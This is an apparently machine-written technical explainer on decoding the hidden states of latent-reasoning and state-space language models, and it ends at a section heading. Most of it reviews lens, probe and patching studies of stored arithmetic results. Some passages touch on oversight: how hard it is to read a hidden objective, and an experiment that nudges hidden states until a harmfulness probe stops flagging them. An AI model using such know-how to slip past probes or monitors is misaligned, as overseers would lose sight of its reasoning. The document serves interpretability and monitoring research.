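# What can be read from the hidden states of continuous-thought and state-space language models

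## How models carry state in vectors, and the tools that read it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Many current models answer hard questions by first writing out their intermediate reasoning, which anyone can read. Other designs do part of that work in vectors, lists of numbers that pass from one step of the computation to the next without becoming words. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, try to decode these vectors. They may look for the partial result of a sum, the next move in a search or, in principle, the goal that a system pursues. Their success depends on how a given model produces its vectors and on the tool they use to read them.

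### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research in this field, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table gives each token a vector (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2), and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. At each position, a layer uses a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier positions, then adds the result to the existing vector. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

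After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, one per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

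A language model with twelve layers updates its hidden state twelve times before it must output a token. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer, gets around this limit because each written token becomes input for another pass through all the layers. Each pass adds only one token to the input, regardless of what else the final hidden state contained. Some of that other information is still available, because later positions can use attention to read the stored internal states of earlier ones. Designs that carry state in vectors pass more information between steps, but they remove the intermediate text that a person could read.

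### Three ways to carry state

The most direct change is to skip the word. The model takes the hidden state at the end of the stack and uses it, unconverted, as its next input. In symbols,

h(t+1) = TF(h(1..t)),

where TF is the whole stack of layers and h(1..t) are the input vectors so far, beginning with the embedded question. A hidden state that goes back in this way is a continuous thought, or latent token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known version, Coconut. One special token switches the model into latent mode and another switches it back to ordinary text. In between, the model produces no words at all. Multiplying a continuous thought by the output matrix still gives a distribution over the vocabulary, but training never asks that distribution to mean anything.

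Training such a model is difficult because there is no text to train the thoughts on. Hao and colleagues start from worked solutions in text and remove the text in stages. Suppose a solution has three written steps: 3 + 4 = 7, then 7 × 2 = 14, then 14 − 5 = 9. The model first learns to write all three. At stage k, k × c continuous thoughts replace the first k steps, where c is the number of thoughts per step. With c = 2, the setting for arithmetic, the model at stage 2 reads the question, produces four thoughts, and then has to write "14 − 5 = 9" and the answer. The training loss covers only the remaining text, not the question or the thoughts. Training therefore favors thoughts that make later text easier to predict, but it doesn't require a thought to encode the step it replaced, so anyone decoding a thought can't assume that it does.

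On GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths word problems, a GPT-2 trained in these stages answers 34.1% correctly with six thoughts, against 16.5% for one that answers at once and 42.9% for one that writes out its reasoning. The stages are essential, since accuracy fell to 14.4% when Hao and colleagues trained directly on the last one. When they kept the full curriculum but replaced the thoughts with identical, contentless "pause" tokens, accuracy was 24.1%, so part of the gain over answering at once comes from the curriculum and the extra positions, and the rest from the content of the vectors.

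Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, attribute Coconut's shortfall on GSM8k to forgetting between stages, and replace the curriculum with self-distillation. One network plays two roles. As teacher it learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer; as student it gets the same question, produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third term in the loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer appears. The whole objective is

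L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(KD),

where the first two terms are ordinary next-token losses and L(KD) is the average absolute difference between the two hidden states at the colon, taken over every layer. The gradient of that last term flows only into the student. The reason for choosing the colon is that the teacher's state there has already attended to all of the written reasoning, which shifts it by a roughly additive amount, and the student can learn to reproduce the shift.

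With GPT-2, CODI reaches 43.7% on GSM8k, close to the 44.1% of written reasoning, but only 24.5% without the alignment term. Shen and colleagues also had to delete the last written step from the teacher's reasoning, because otherwise the state at the colon could copy the result from that step. With the step left in, accuracy drops to 31.7%. With the larger Llama 3.2 1B, CODI reaches 55.6%, against 61.6% for written reasoning. Its thoughts, like Coconut's, have no targets of their own, but the state at the colon has to match one computed after the written reasoning, which indirectly pushes the thoughts towards carrying the same results.

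Recurrent depth keeps the sequence as it is and runs the same layers several times over it. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, on this plan. An input block turns the tokens x into vectors e = P(x). A state s(0) starts as random noise, and a looped block refines it:

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r.

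An output block then converts s(r) into next-token probabilities. Huginn has two layers in the input block, four in the loop and two in the output block, so it is 132 layers deep when the loop runs 32 times. The loop receives e on every pass because, if it received e only at the start, its result would depend on the starting state and would not settle reliably. Geiping and colleagues chose the number of passes at random during training so that the model would work at many depths.

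Coconut and looped models are formally similar. Coconut extends the sequence by a new hidden state at each step, while a looped model recomputes the hidden states of the whole sequence at each pass. Xu and Sato (2026) define both in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* and prove that both can evaluate a computation in a number of iterations proportional to its depth (the longest chain of dependent operations), whereas their construction for written reasoning takes steps proportional to its total size. The proof assumes a network wide enough for one vector to hold several intermediate results at once (superposition). In a looped model, each loop requires another full pass through the shared block, and standard implementations store a separate set of attention data for each loop, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026).

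In a state-space model, the carried vector is a memory of the text. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), the main family of these models, updates the vector at each token by h(t) = Āh(t−1) + B̄x(t), where x(t) is the layer's current input and the weights Ā and B̄ depend on that input. The vector has a fixed size however long the text grows, so it must compress the context, whereas attention stores all of it and looks things up in it.

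### Lenses: from a vector to words

The simplest tool for reading a hidden state borrows the model's own last step. The logit lens multiplies a hidden state h from anywhere in the network by the output matrix and converts the scores to probabilities:

p = softmax(Uh).

What goes in is one vector. Out comes a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the lens needs no training and no labels.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, "seven", "eight" and "the", and hidden states of three numbers. Let the row of U for "seven" be (1, 0, 0), the row for "eight" (0, 1, 0) and the row for "the" (−1, 0, 0). A hidden state h = (2, 1, 5) then scores 2 for "seven", 1 for "eight" and −2 for "the". Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which sum to about 10.24, so the lens gives "seven" a probability of 0.72, "eight" 0.27 and "the" 0.01. (Real models also rescale the vector before this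 step.) Every row has a zero in the third position, so changing the third number in h from 5 to 500 would not change these probabilities. Real output matrices have far more rows than a hidden state has coordinates, and few directions have no effect on the scores, but the lens can still show content as noise if it doesn't point towards a particular word.

The lens can also be wrong when a middle layer stores its evidence in a different arrangement from the one the output matrix expects. Suppose an earlier layer keeps the evidence for "seven" in the second coordinate and the evidence for "eight" in the first, and a later layer swaps them back. The earlier layer's hidden state for the same situation is (1, 2, 5), and the lens wrongly reports "eight" at 0.71, although the state contains all the information.

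In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where successive layers close in on the final prediction, but poorly on several other model families. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some words over others. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, this bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured against the model's real output. For comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

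Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a small learned transformation to the hidden state before the output matrix. For each layer, they fit a matrix A and an offset b so that applying the logit lens to Ah + b gives a distribution as close as possible to the model's final output at that position. In the toy example, A would swap the first two coordinates, and "seven" would return to 0.72. To test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, Belrose and colleagues erased the directions in the hidden state that most influence the lens, and found that the model's own output tended to change disproportionately as well.

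The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final next-token prediction, so despite its accuracy it shows what the model is about to output and can miss partial results that the model is not about to output. That target is doubtful for a continuous thought, because the model emits no token at that position and training never shaped its next-token distribution there. Lens readings of continuous thoughts therefore mostly use the plain logit lens, which works to the extent that training happened to leave the thoughts in a word-like form. In a state-space model, either lens can read a layer's output but not the recurrent state, whose shape is incompatible with the unembedding matrix U.

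### Probes, patches and ablations

A linear probe tests hidden states for one characteristic that the researcher chooses, without using the model's vocabulary. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. *LPASS* (2025), a later study of code models, describes the usual method, in which researchers place a simple classifier after each layer and train it to predict the characteristic from the hidden states, using labels fixed in advance. The probe outputs a predicted label, and its accuracy is measured on a test set. In the toy example, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would read the third coordinate, which the lens cannot reach. If that coordinate tracked whether the problem is about money, the probe would be right every time.

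A probe can detect only variables chosen in advance, and training it requires examples with known answers. Its accuracy also measures only correlation. Belrose and colleagues stress that probes can rely on features that have nothing to do with how the model performs its task. Accuracy can be misleadingly high because the variable follows from an easier feature of the input, or because the probe is powerful enough to compute the variable itself. If a hidden state contains 3 and 4 in accessible form, for example, a sufficiently powerful probe can output 7 whether or not the model ever added them. Keeping the probe linear limits the second problem, and training the same probe on scrambled labels gives a baseline for comparison.

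Lenses and probes observe. The other two tools interfere with the computation and watch the output.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. For example, one input might be (3 + 4) × 2, with answer 14, and the other (5 + 3) × 2, with answer 16. If the researcher replaces the state thought to hold the 7 with the corresponding state from the second problem, and the model then answers 16, that state carried the intermediate sum, or at least the difference between the two problems. The two inputs must differ as little as possible because a patch replaces everything in the vector at once. Each continuous thought also depends on those before it, so in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) keep the earlier thoughts, overwrite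 one, and regenerate all that follow.

Ablation is a cruder method that replaces a state with zero or its average over many inputs and measures how many answers change. Li and colleagues zeroed each of six thoughts in turn, in Coconut and CODI models of three sizes. On GSM8k, several models changed their answers on 10 to 20% of problems or more, depending on which thought was zeroed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Larger models were less sensitive on both datasets.

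Ablation can overstate or understate how much a state matters. Setting a state to zero may produce a value that never occurs in normal operation, so the output may break for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Replacing the state with an average reduces this problem. Conversely, if a model stores a number in two places, removing one copy may not change the answer. A low rate of changed answers therefore means that the remaining states were enough, not that the removed state held no information.

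### Decodable and used

A variable is decodable if some tool can read it from the state. It is used if changing it there changes the output in the way the reading predicts. In the toy example, the probe decodes the money variable perfectly from the third coordinate. But if no later layer reads that coordinate, changing its value doesn't change any answer, so the variable is decodable but not used.

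A reading is better supported when an intervention changes the output in the way that the reading predicts. If zeroing a thought turns 14 into nonsense, the thought mattered, but there is no reason to believe that it held 7. The reading passes a much harder test if replacing the supposed 7 with an 8 turns 14 into 16.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing what a probe reads from a model's hidden states also changes its replies, using Coconut-style versions of four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones by the hidden state. Then, as a model reasoned about a harmful request, they nudged its vectors until the probe no longer flagged them, and had GPT-4o judge whether the reply changed as intended. For Llama 3 8B, nudging the written reasoning tokens worked in 50% of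 cases and nudging the latent tokens in 5%. Nudging every generated token worked every time, so the direction that the probe found does govern the model's behaviour, but changing it at the latent positions had little effect. The low success rate there could partly mean that few latent tokens were altered, because the procedure changes a vector only where the probe's score passes a threshold.

In a second experiment, which needed no probe, Zhang and colleagues swapped reasoning tokens between unrelated questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The swap cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4% with written reasoning, but accuracy with latent tokens barely changed, going from 60.9% to 61.0%. Their conclusion that latent tokens act as placeholders goes too far, for two reasons. Nearly 18% of answers did change after the latent tokens were swapped, so the tokens had some effect.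 The models had also learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles, whereas a model can often answer MMLU questions from the question alone, so the latent tokens may have held little useful information. The larger effects that Li and colleagues saw on arithmetic, with smaller models trained on arithmetic, fit that explanation.

A model can also use a variable that the tools tried so far cannot decode. If the logit lens finds nothing, for example, that shows only that the state does not look like words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied the logit lens to the looped model Huginn as it did arithmetic, along with a variant that first passes the state through Huginn's output block. It found little sign of structured intermediate steps but did not rule them out, and it proposed activation patching as the next test.

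### From a value to an objective

Some kinds of information are much harder to recover from a state than others. A value, such as the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2, is the easiest. It usually corresponds to a single token, so a lens can decode it. The problem supplies the correct label for a probe, and one can predict the specific result a patch should have.

A step is a relation between values, such as adding 3 and 4 and then doubling the sum. To recover it, a researcher has to identify at least two states, show that the second depends on the first, and work out which operation links them. Decoding a 7 and then a 14 is equally consistent with the model doubling the 7, adding 7 to it, or computing the 14 some other way without using the 7.

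At the next level, the state holds a plan or a search frontier. A plan is a sequence of steps the model will take later, and a search frontier is the set of options a search has reached but not yet expanded. Several options may share one vector, each with some weight, and a lens that ranks words cannot by itself distinguish them from ordinary uncertainty about a single answer. Hao and colleagues looked for a frontier in Coconut by forcing the model back into text after one or two thoughts and recording which next steps it considered likely. A conclusive test would delete one option from the state and check that the model stops pursuing it but still pursues the others, which requires knowing where in the vector each option is stored.

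The hardest thing to read from a hidden state is an objective that is absent from the text but determines what the system works towards over many later steps. No single word stands for such an objective, and nobody has a labelled set of states with known hidden objectives unless they planted the objectives themselves. A probe that separates runs under two different instructions may be detecting only the wording of the instructions. Different objectives can also lead to the same next step for a long time, so agreement on the next few tokens is weak evidence of a shared objective. To show that a state carries an objective, an experimenter would have to move the state from a run with one objective into a run with another, and find that the later behaviour follows the transplanted objective over many steps and in situations where the two objectives call for different actions.

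## Intermediate results stored in continuous thoughts

Stored values are easiest to look for in arithmetic, because the problem determines in advance which numbers should appear. CODI models suit this search because they also learn to write out their reasoning, which may keep their vectors close to those that represent words.

### Partial results in a three-step problem

In December 2025, interpretability researchers described a short project on a CODI model they had built on Llama 3.2 1B and trained on GSM8k and CommonsenseQA. The model runs six latent iterations. The researchers count seven vectors because they start with the one at the marker that opens the reasoning.

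Before examining what the vectors contain, the researchers tested whether the vectors help. Shen and colleagues had compared CODI with a separate model trained only on questions and final answers. CODI also sees worked solutions during training, so it could score higher without using its vectors. The researchers therefore trained a single network to answer immediately, write out its reasoning, or reason in six vectors, depending on control tokens. On GSM8k it scored 36.7% answering immediately, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with vectors, so the vectors added about five points, nearly as much as written reasoning. The gain from the vectors was larger on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems (67.8% to 83.3%), under three points on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, and absent on CommonsenseQA.

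The decoding experiment used 1,000 three-step problems, made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each current member recruits 2 others. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

The logit lens showed 8 strongly at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. At most other positions it gave only low-probability tokens with no obvious meaning. The pattern held across the 1,000 problems, including those the model got wrong. Many of its mistakes therefore can't come from failing to compute the partial results. The lens never showed 24, which is expected because CODI's training solutions omit the last step.

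To test whether the model uses the 8 and the 16, the researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, accuracy fell noticeably when those problems had a different partial result, but did not change when they had the same one. The problems with the same partial result had different stories and often different numbers, so the partial result was the main thing they shared with the original. At the remaining positions, neither average lowered accuracy, and even random vectors could replace the last two without lowering it.

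The researchers also tested whether the patch produced a specific new answer. For example, if the fifth vector comes from problems whose second result is 20, a model that adds it to the 8 should answer 28 instead of 24. The unpatched model almost never gave the predicted answer. The patched model gave it much more often, and a random replacement had much less effect, so disruption alone can't explain the change. In many cases, though, the patched model still gave its original answer. The prompt still described the problem whose answer is 24, and the researchers had found signs that the model computes some partial results, and sometimes the answer, while it is still reading the question.

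They then tried to remove that second route by averaging the model's internal states on the prompt over 50 versions of each template with different numbers. This blurs the numbers but keeps the structure of the problem. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost nothing, and putting the original continuous thoughts back raised it to about 20%. Thoughts averaged over other problems with the same partial results did just as well, while thoughts with different partial results restored nothing. The two stored numbers therefore account for nearly all of what the thoughts contribute in this test. Accuracy remained well below normal, even though 8 + 16 needs no other number from the prompt. Damage from the averaging may explain part of the shortfall, and part probably reflects how much of the ordinary answer comes straight from the prompt.

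These are the strongest tests of whether a continuous thought stores a value, but they cover a narrow range. Every template had exactly two intermediate steps, so the researchers knew where to look. They also warned that a model trained by reinforcement learning, with no written solutions to imitate, might develop vectors that cannot be read with a lens.

### Storage and computation in alternation

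In that model, readable thoughts alternate with unreadable ones. *Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 workshop paper on CODI, suggests this is because even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps carry out operations on them. Its evidence includes interventions as well as readings. Disturbing the features that represent numbers hurt performance most at even steps, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after odd steps.

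The Llama result probably looks like the opposite only because the vectors are numbered differently. The values there are at the third and fifth vectors, which become numbers two and four if the vector at the opening marker counts as zero. The stored results are then on even steps in both cases.

A series of informal blog posts applied tuned lenses to the same trained Llama model, counting vectors from zero. The correct value appeared most often at vectors 2 and 4, both as the lens's top prediction and among its top ten. The lens's predictions were least certain at vectors 3 and 5, which would fit computation in progress. So far, these results agree with *Scratchpad Thinking*.

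On other points the posts conflict with the earlier work or with one another. The blogger reports that a tuned lens reveals the final answer at odd steps, where the plain lens shows nothing. However, the example is the team problem, and the post gives its answer as 10, which is 3 + 5 + 2, when the correct answer is 24. The lens may have picked up a wrong answer that the model was computing or a sum of the numbers in the prompt. Neither would show that the thoughts contain 24. The posts also use "final answer" and "intermediate answer" for what seems to be the same measurement. They treat the uncertainty at vectors 3 and 5 as a match for the patching result at the third and fifth vectors, although the two counts start from different places.

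In the posts, a tuned lens trained on CODI's own thoughts did worse than one trained on ordinary text. It returned the end-of-reasoning marker for every vector from the sixth on. A lens trained only on the odd-numbered thoughts printed numbers everywhere, even at positions before the reasoning had begun. With so few positions to learn from, a tuned lens can reproduce what is typical of a position and miss what the particular vector contains.

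Another informal report, by neverix, finds the same alternation in a GPT-2 CODI model but assigns the thoughts different roles. Partial results are readable at odd-numbered thoughts, while the even-numbered ones look like random characters. neverix suspects that each unreadable thought stores the result computed by the previous thought, since it attends most strongly to that thought. In the Llama model, overwriting the unreadable vectors with values from other problems made no difference, which is evidence against a hidden store there. This does not rule out a store in GPT-2, or a spare copy that the model can do without.

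Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, asked whether the alternation is related to latent reasoning at all. They trained several GPT-2 models on GSM8k and compared the logit lens readings at the thought positions with the steps of the annotated solutions. One control followed Coconut's curriculum but used fixed, learned tokens in place of fed-back vectors. Another had learned only to write out its reasoning, and the researchers forced thought positions into its input. The alternation also appeared in Coconut and in this second control, though its strength and timing varied. The fixed-token control produced readable intermediate results more often than CODI but solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%.

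A fixed token carries no information of its own, but the layers above it can still attend to the question and compute something there. Readable partial results at a thought position therefore don't show that feeding vectors back produced them, and their frequency is a poor guide to how well a model solves problems. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 1B, the strict alternation disappeared from CODI. This is hard to reconcile with the other Llama results. The difference may come from the problems, since GSM8k questions vary in their number of steps while the templates always had three, or from the training, which also differed between the two Llama models. No published test separates these explanations.

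The controls don't undermine the patching results, because patching directly tests whether the model uses its thoughts. Aswal and colleagues also found, through their own interventions, that CODI's thoughts matter on arithmetic. They gave a model a problem with a different answer, then copied in all the thoughts from the original problem. In CODI this restored much of the original output for both GPT-2 and Llama, while copying a single thought into the GPT-2 model had a small effect. Removing the thoughts at test time cut accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6% in the GPT-2 version and from 44.6% to 23.5% in the Llama version.

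Llama lost 21 points when Aswal and colleagues removed its continuous thoughts, much more than the five-point gap between answering at once and using vectors in the three-mode model. The three-mode model had practised answering at once, whereas Llama had always had the thoughts. Removing them shows how much a trained model depends on them. The smaller gap in the three-mode model comes closer to showing what the thoughts make possible.

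### A task with a known state at every step

Word problems are an awkward test of step-by-step computation because a model can often reach the answer in several ways. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every step depends on the one before. The model receives a list of numbers x(1), x(2) and so on, and must compute

s(1) = x(1), s(t) = s(t−1) · x(t) + 1 mod 50,

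where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 3 and 4, the state goes from 7 to 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and then to 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39. This is a two-hop problem, and 22 is its bridge state, the intermediate value that the model has to compute before it can take the next step.

The network was a small transformer with three layers and two attention heads. It used six continuous thoughts and was trained with the CODI method on solutions that list every state. Liang and Pan knew the correct state at every step of every problem, so they could look for each state at each position.

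In two-hop problems, the bridge state was readable at all six thoughts. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the thought, compared with 0.02 for a random guess among 50 values. Linear probes identified it with confidence close to 1, but they were applied only to problems that the model had solved, so they describe successful runs. The probes also detected the bridge state at the opening marker, after the second layer, which means that the model had computed the value before it produced its first thought and that the thoughts mostly kept it available.

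Probes could not recover the last input, x(3), from any of the thoughts, but they could recover it at the marker just before the answer, where several attention heads attended directly to the position of x(3) in the question. The model therefore combines the bridge state with the last input only at the end.

Activation patching confirmed both routes. Liang and Pan corrupted one input by doubling it (mod 50), which gave a wrong answer, and then copied in clean states from the correct run. When they corrupted x(2), which changes the bridge state, a clean state at the opening marker after the second layer restored every answer. A clean first thought restored about 80% of answers and a clean second thought about 70% in the earlier layers. Later thoughts restored none. When they corrupted x(3), clean thoughts never helped, but a clean state at the answer marker after the second layer restored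 every answer.

They also swapped hidden states between two problems with the same last input and different bridge states. Putting problem B's hidden state into problem A produced B's answer in 90.1% of cases at the opening marker, 80.1% at the first thought and 71.5% at the second. By the fifth thought the rate was 0.5%, although the lens could still read the bridge state there.

The fifth thought therefore looks decodable but unused, and a final experiment shows why that label is too simple. Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the thoughts and to the markers on either side of them, which left only 3.8% of answers correct. They then reopened one position at a time:

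| Only position left open | Answers still correct |
|---|---|
| Opening marker | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 97% |
| Thought 3 | 94% |
| Thought 4 | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 28% |
| Closing marker | 4% |

The fifth thought holds a copy of the bridge state that can support nearly half of the answers when nothing else is available. Normally the earlier copies outweigh it, so overwriting it alone has almost no effect. Changing the state at the opening marker does change the answer, but the answer position gets little from the marker directly, so the value must travel through the thoughts that follow. A monitor that tested positions one at a time would therefore give misleading results for both the fifth thought and the marker.

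### What remains readable in longer chains

A three-hop problem has two bridge states. In most of Liang and Pan's training runs, the model formed both, with the earlier one appearing at the start of the thoughts and the later one near the closing marker. In some runs with other random seeds or slightly different networks, only the later one was readable.

Liang and Pan tested problems of 4, 5, 7, 9 and 31 hops and found no sequence of states in the thoughts with either the lens or the probes. They reliably found only the last bridge state before the answer, and sometimes the last two. In a five-hop problem, for example, s(4) was readable in the early thoughts and s(5) towards the end, but s(2) and s(3) were missing. The last input still went directly to the answer position.

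At 31 hops, the model mainly represented the last state or two in every configuration Liang and Pan tried, which ranged from 1 to 20 thoughts and from two to seven layers, with up to eight attention heads. Adding thoughts did not produce a longer chain, so a lack of positions doesn't seem to explain why the model represents so few states, even though six thoughts can't give 30 bridge states a position each.

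The training objective mattered more. When Liang and Pan removed the alignment term from CODI's loss, the last bridge state stayed readable. When they also removed the teacher's loss on written reasoning, that state could no longer be read reliably. This supports the suspicion, raised by the Llama experiments, that the readable numbers in CODI's thoughts depend a good deal on the same network also learning to produce written solutions.

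### Why a model can forget earlier values

Liang and Pan attribute the missing states to a property of the task that they call compressibility. Suppose the next input is 10. A state of 7 becomes 7 × 10 + 1 = 71, which is 21 modulo 50. A state of 12 becomes 121, which is also 21 modulo 50. The rest of the problem doesn't depend on whether the state was 7 or 12, so the model can discard the difference without affecting the answer. All ten states from 2 to 47 in steps of five lead to 21. An input of 10 therefore reduces 50 possible states to five.

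An input x merges states in groups of size d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus. With modulus 50, d is 10 for x = 10 and 1 for x = 3, so an input of 3 merges no states. Successive merges can erase all information about earlier states. After an input of 10, the state must be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, and if the next input is 5, all five become 6. A model that receives 10 followed by 5 can therefore compute the state without using any earlier input.

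Such inputs are common, since 29 of the 49 possible inputs from 1 to 49 share a factor with 50 and merge some states. The chance that none of the last three inputs merges states is (20/49)³, or about 7%. The answer to a long problem thus depends mainly on its last few inputs and a coarse summary of the earlier ones, so a model with limited capacity does well to use it for the last states.

A prime modulus removes this escape. With modulus 47 and input 10, the state 7 becomes 24 and the state 12 becomes 27. No nonzero input merges any states, because a prime shares no factor with a smaller number. Every early input continues to matter, and the model has to carry the exact state through every step. CODI did far worse under these conditions. Liang and Pan trained models for each modulus from 41 to 50 on problems of up to 32 inputs, and measured accuracy over all lengths together:

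| Modulus | Factors | Written reasoning | CODI | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | prime | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 | prime | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 | prime | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 49 | 7 × 7 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 44 | 2 × 2 × 11 | 97.3% | 34.2% | 18.4% |
| 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 42 | 2 × 3 × 7 | 100.0% | 66.4% | 35.7% |
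| 45 | 3 × 3 × 5 | 100.0% | 67.1% | 39.9% |
| 48 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

The differences among the non-prime moduli also fit this explanation. With modulus 46, an even input erases only whether the state was odd or even. The state's remainder after division by 23 survives every input except 23, so the model must remember almost as much as it would with a prime modulus, and it scores almost as badly. With modulus 49, only one input in eight merges any states. With modulus 48, about two thirds of the inputs do, and repeated even inputs keep merging the states that remain, so early inputs soon stop mattering.

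With prime moduli, the last bridge state also disappeared from the thoughts. This cannot all be due to a long memory, because at modulus 41 the trace was already unreliable in two-hop problems, where the model carries only one number and where the same network had no trouble at modulus 50. Some of the difficulty with primes probably comes from learning the multiplication itself from 2,500 examples per length. Written reasoning also did poorly at modulus 43, and the model that answered without reasoning did worst on the primes and on 46.

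Liang and Pan therefore tested the idea on a second task without multiplication. The model learns eight fixed functions, each of which turns one of 50 states into another, and then has to apply a sequence of them. Some functions are permutations, which keep all 50 states distinct, and the others merge states. The experimenter chooses the proportion of permutations, so each function's difficulty no longer comes from number theory.

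In two-, three- and four-hop problems, the intermediate states were readable step by step in the thoughts, even when every function was a permutation. This shows that the network had learned the individual functions, a control that the prime moduli lacked. At five hops, the full chain was readable when every function merged states, only the late states were readable when 20 to 80% of the functions were permutations, and no reliable chain remained when all of them were. At seven and nine hops, the last bridge state was readable only if some functions merged states. Liang and Pan conclude that the limit on the number of hops varies with the task, the size of the network and the amount of training.

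With prime moduli, CODI gets more than 90% of the answers wrong, so missing states there mostly reflect failed computation. At modulus 50, the model still solves many problems even though its early states can't be read. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, since the model doesn't need much of that history for the task, but the lens and the linear probes would also miss a value stored in a form they can't detect.

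## Recovering and checking a whole line of reasoning

Decoding a 16 from one vector recovers one piece of a solution. Recovering all of it means finding every intermediate result, in an order in which each could have led to the next. Until recently, people mostly did this by eye, on a few problems at a time. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) automates this with two algorithms. One searches a model's thoughts for a solution the researcher already knows, and the other tries to build a solution from only the thoughts and the question. The paper tests both on Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with six thoughts each. It uses only GSM8k because the models hardly needed their thoughts on two logic datasets.

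### Searching for a known solution

In one GSM8k problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has won 5 fewer. Together they hold a tenth of all the medals, and the model has to find how many medals were awarded in all. The annotated solution is 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39, then 39 × 10 = 390.

Backtracking, the search for a known solution, applies the logit lens to every vector, keeps the ten highest-ranked tokens at each, and works from the end of the solution to its beginning. It first checks that 390 is among the top ten at the position where the model answers. The last step computes 390 from 39 and 10, so the search moves back through the vectors looking for those two numbers. When it finds 39, it adds 22 and 17 to the numbers it is looking for and continues towards the first vector. It succeeds if it finds every number earlier than the result computed from it. It ignores operators, because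 the lens rarely shows a plus or minus sign in a thought.

Both intermediate results are easy to find in the CODI version of Llama. The lens's top number is 17 at the third vector and 39 at the fifth, counting the vector at the opening marker as the first. Patching found stored results at the same positions in the other Llama model. The 22, the 5 and the 10 are harder to find because CODI's thoughts seldom show the numbers that go into a step. But all three appear in the question, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search both with and without numbers from the question.

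More can be read from the vectors of Coconut on GPT-2. In another problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lens ranks "3" second and "10" third at the first vector, "30" first at the second, "5" second and "8" third at the fourth, and "40" first at the fifth. A reader can recover the whole solution (10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70) without looking at the question.

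Over the 1,194 test problems with a usable annotated solution, the search succeeded on these shares of the answers that each model got right:

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8k | Search may use question numbers | Search may not use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 93% | 65% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 71% | 8–17% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 35.7% | 65–71% | 8–17% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 56.0% | 65–71% | 8–17% |

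These figures count a match with any valid solution to a problem, and each problem has between one and ten (median five). If only the original annotated solution counts, the figure for Coconut on GPT-2 falls from 65% to 54%.

A search through ten tokens at each of seven vectors might succeed by luck. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions borrowed from other problems. Even the best of five borrowed solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time with question numbers allowed, so the lens readings don't match just any solution. But a borrowed solution involves different numbers and usually a different answer. A stricter control would use wrong solutions built from the problem's own numbers, which a lenient search is most likely to accept.

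### Why the question's numbers matter so much

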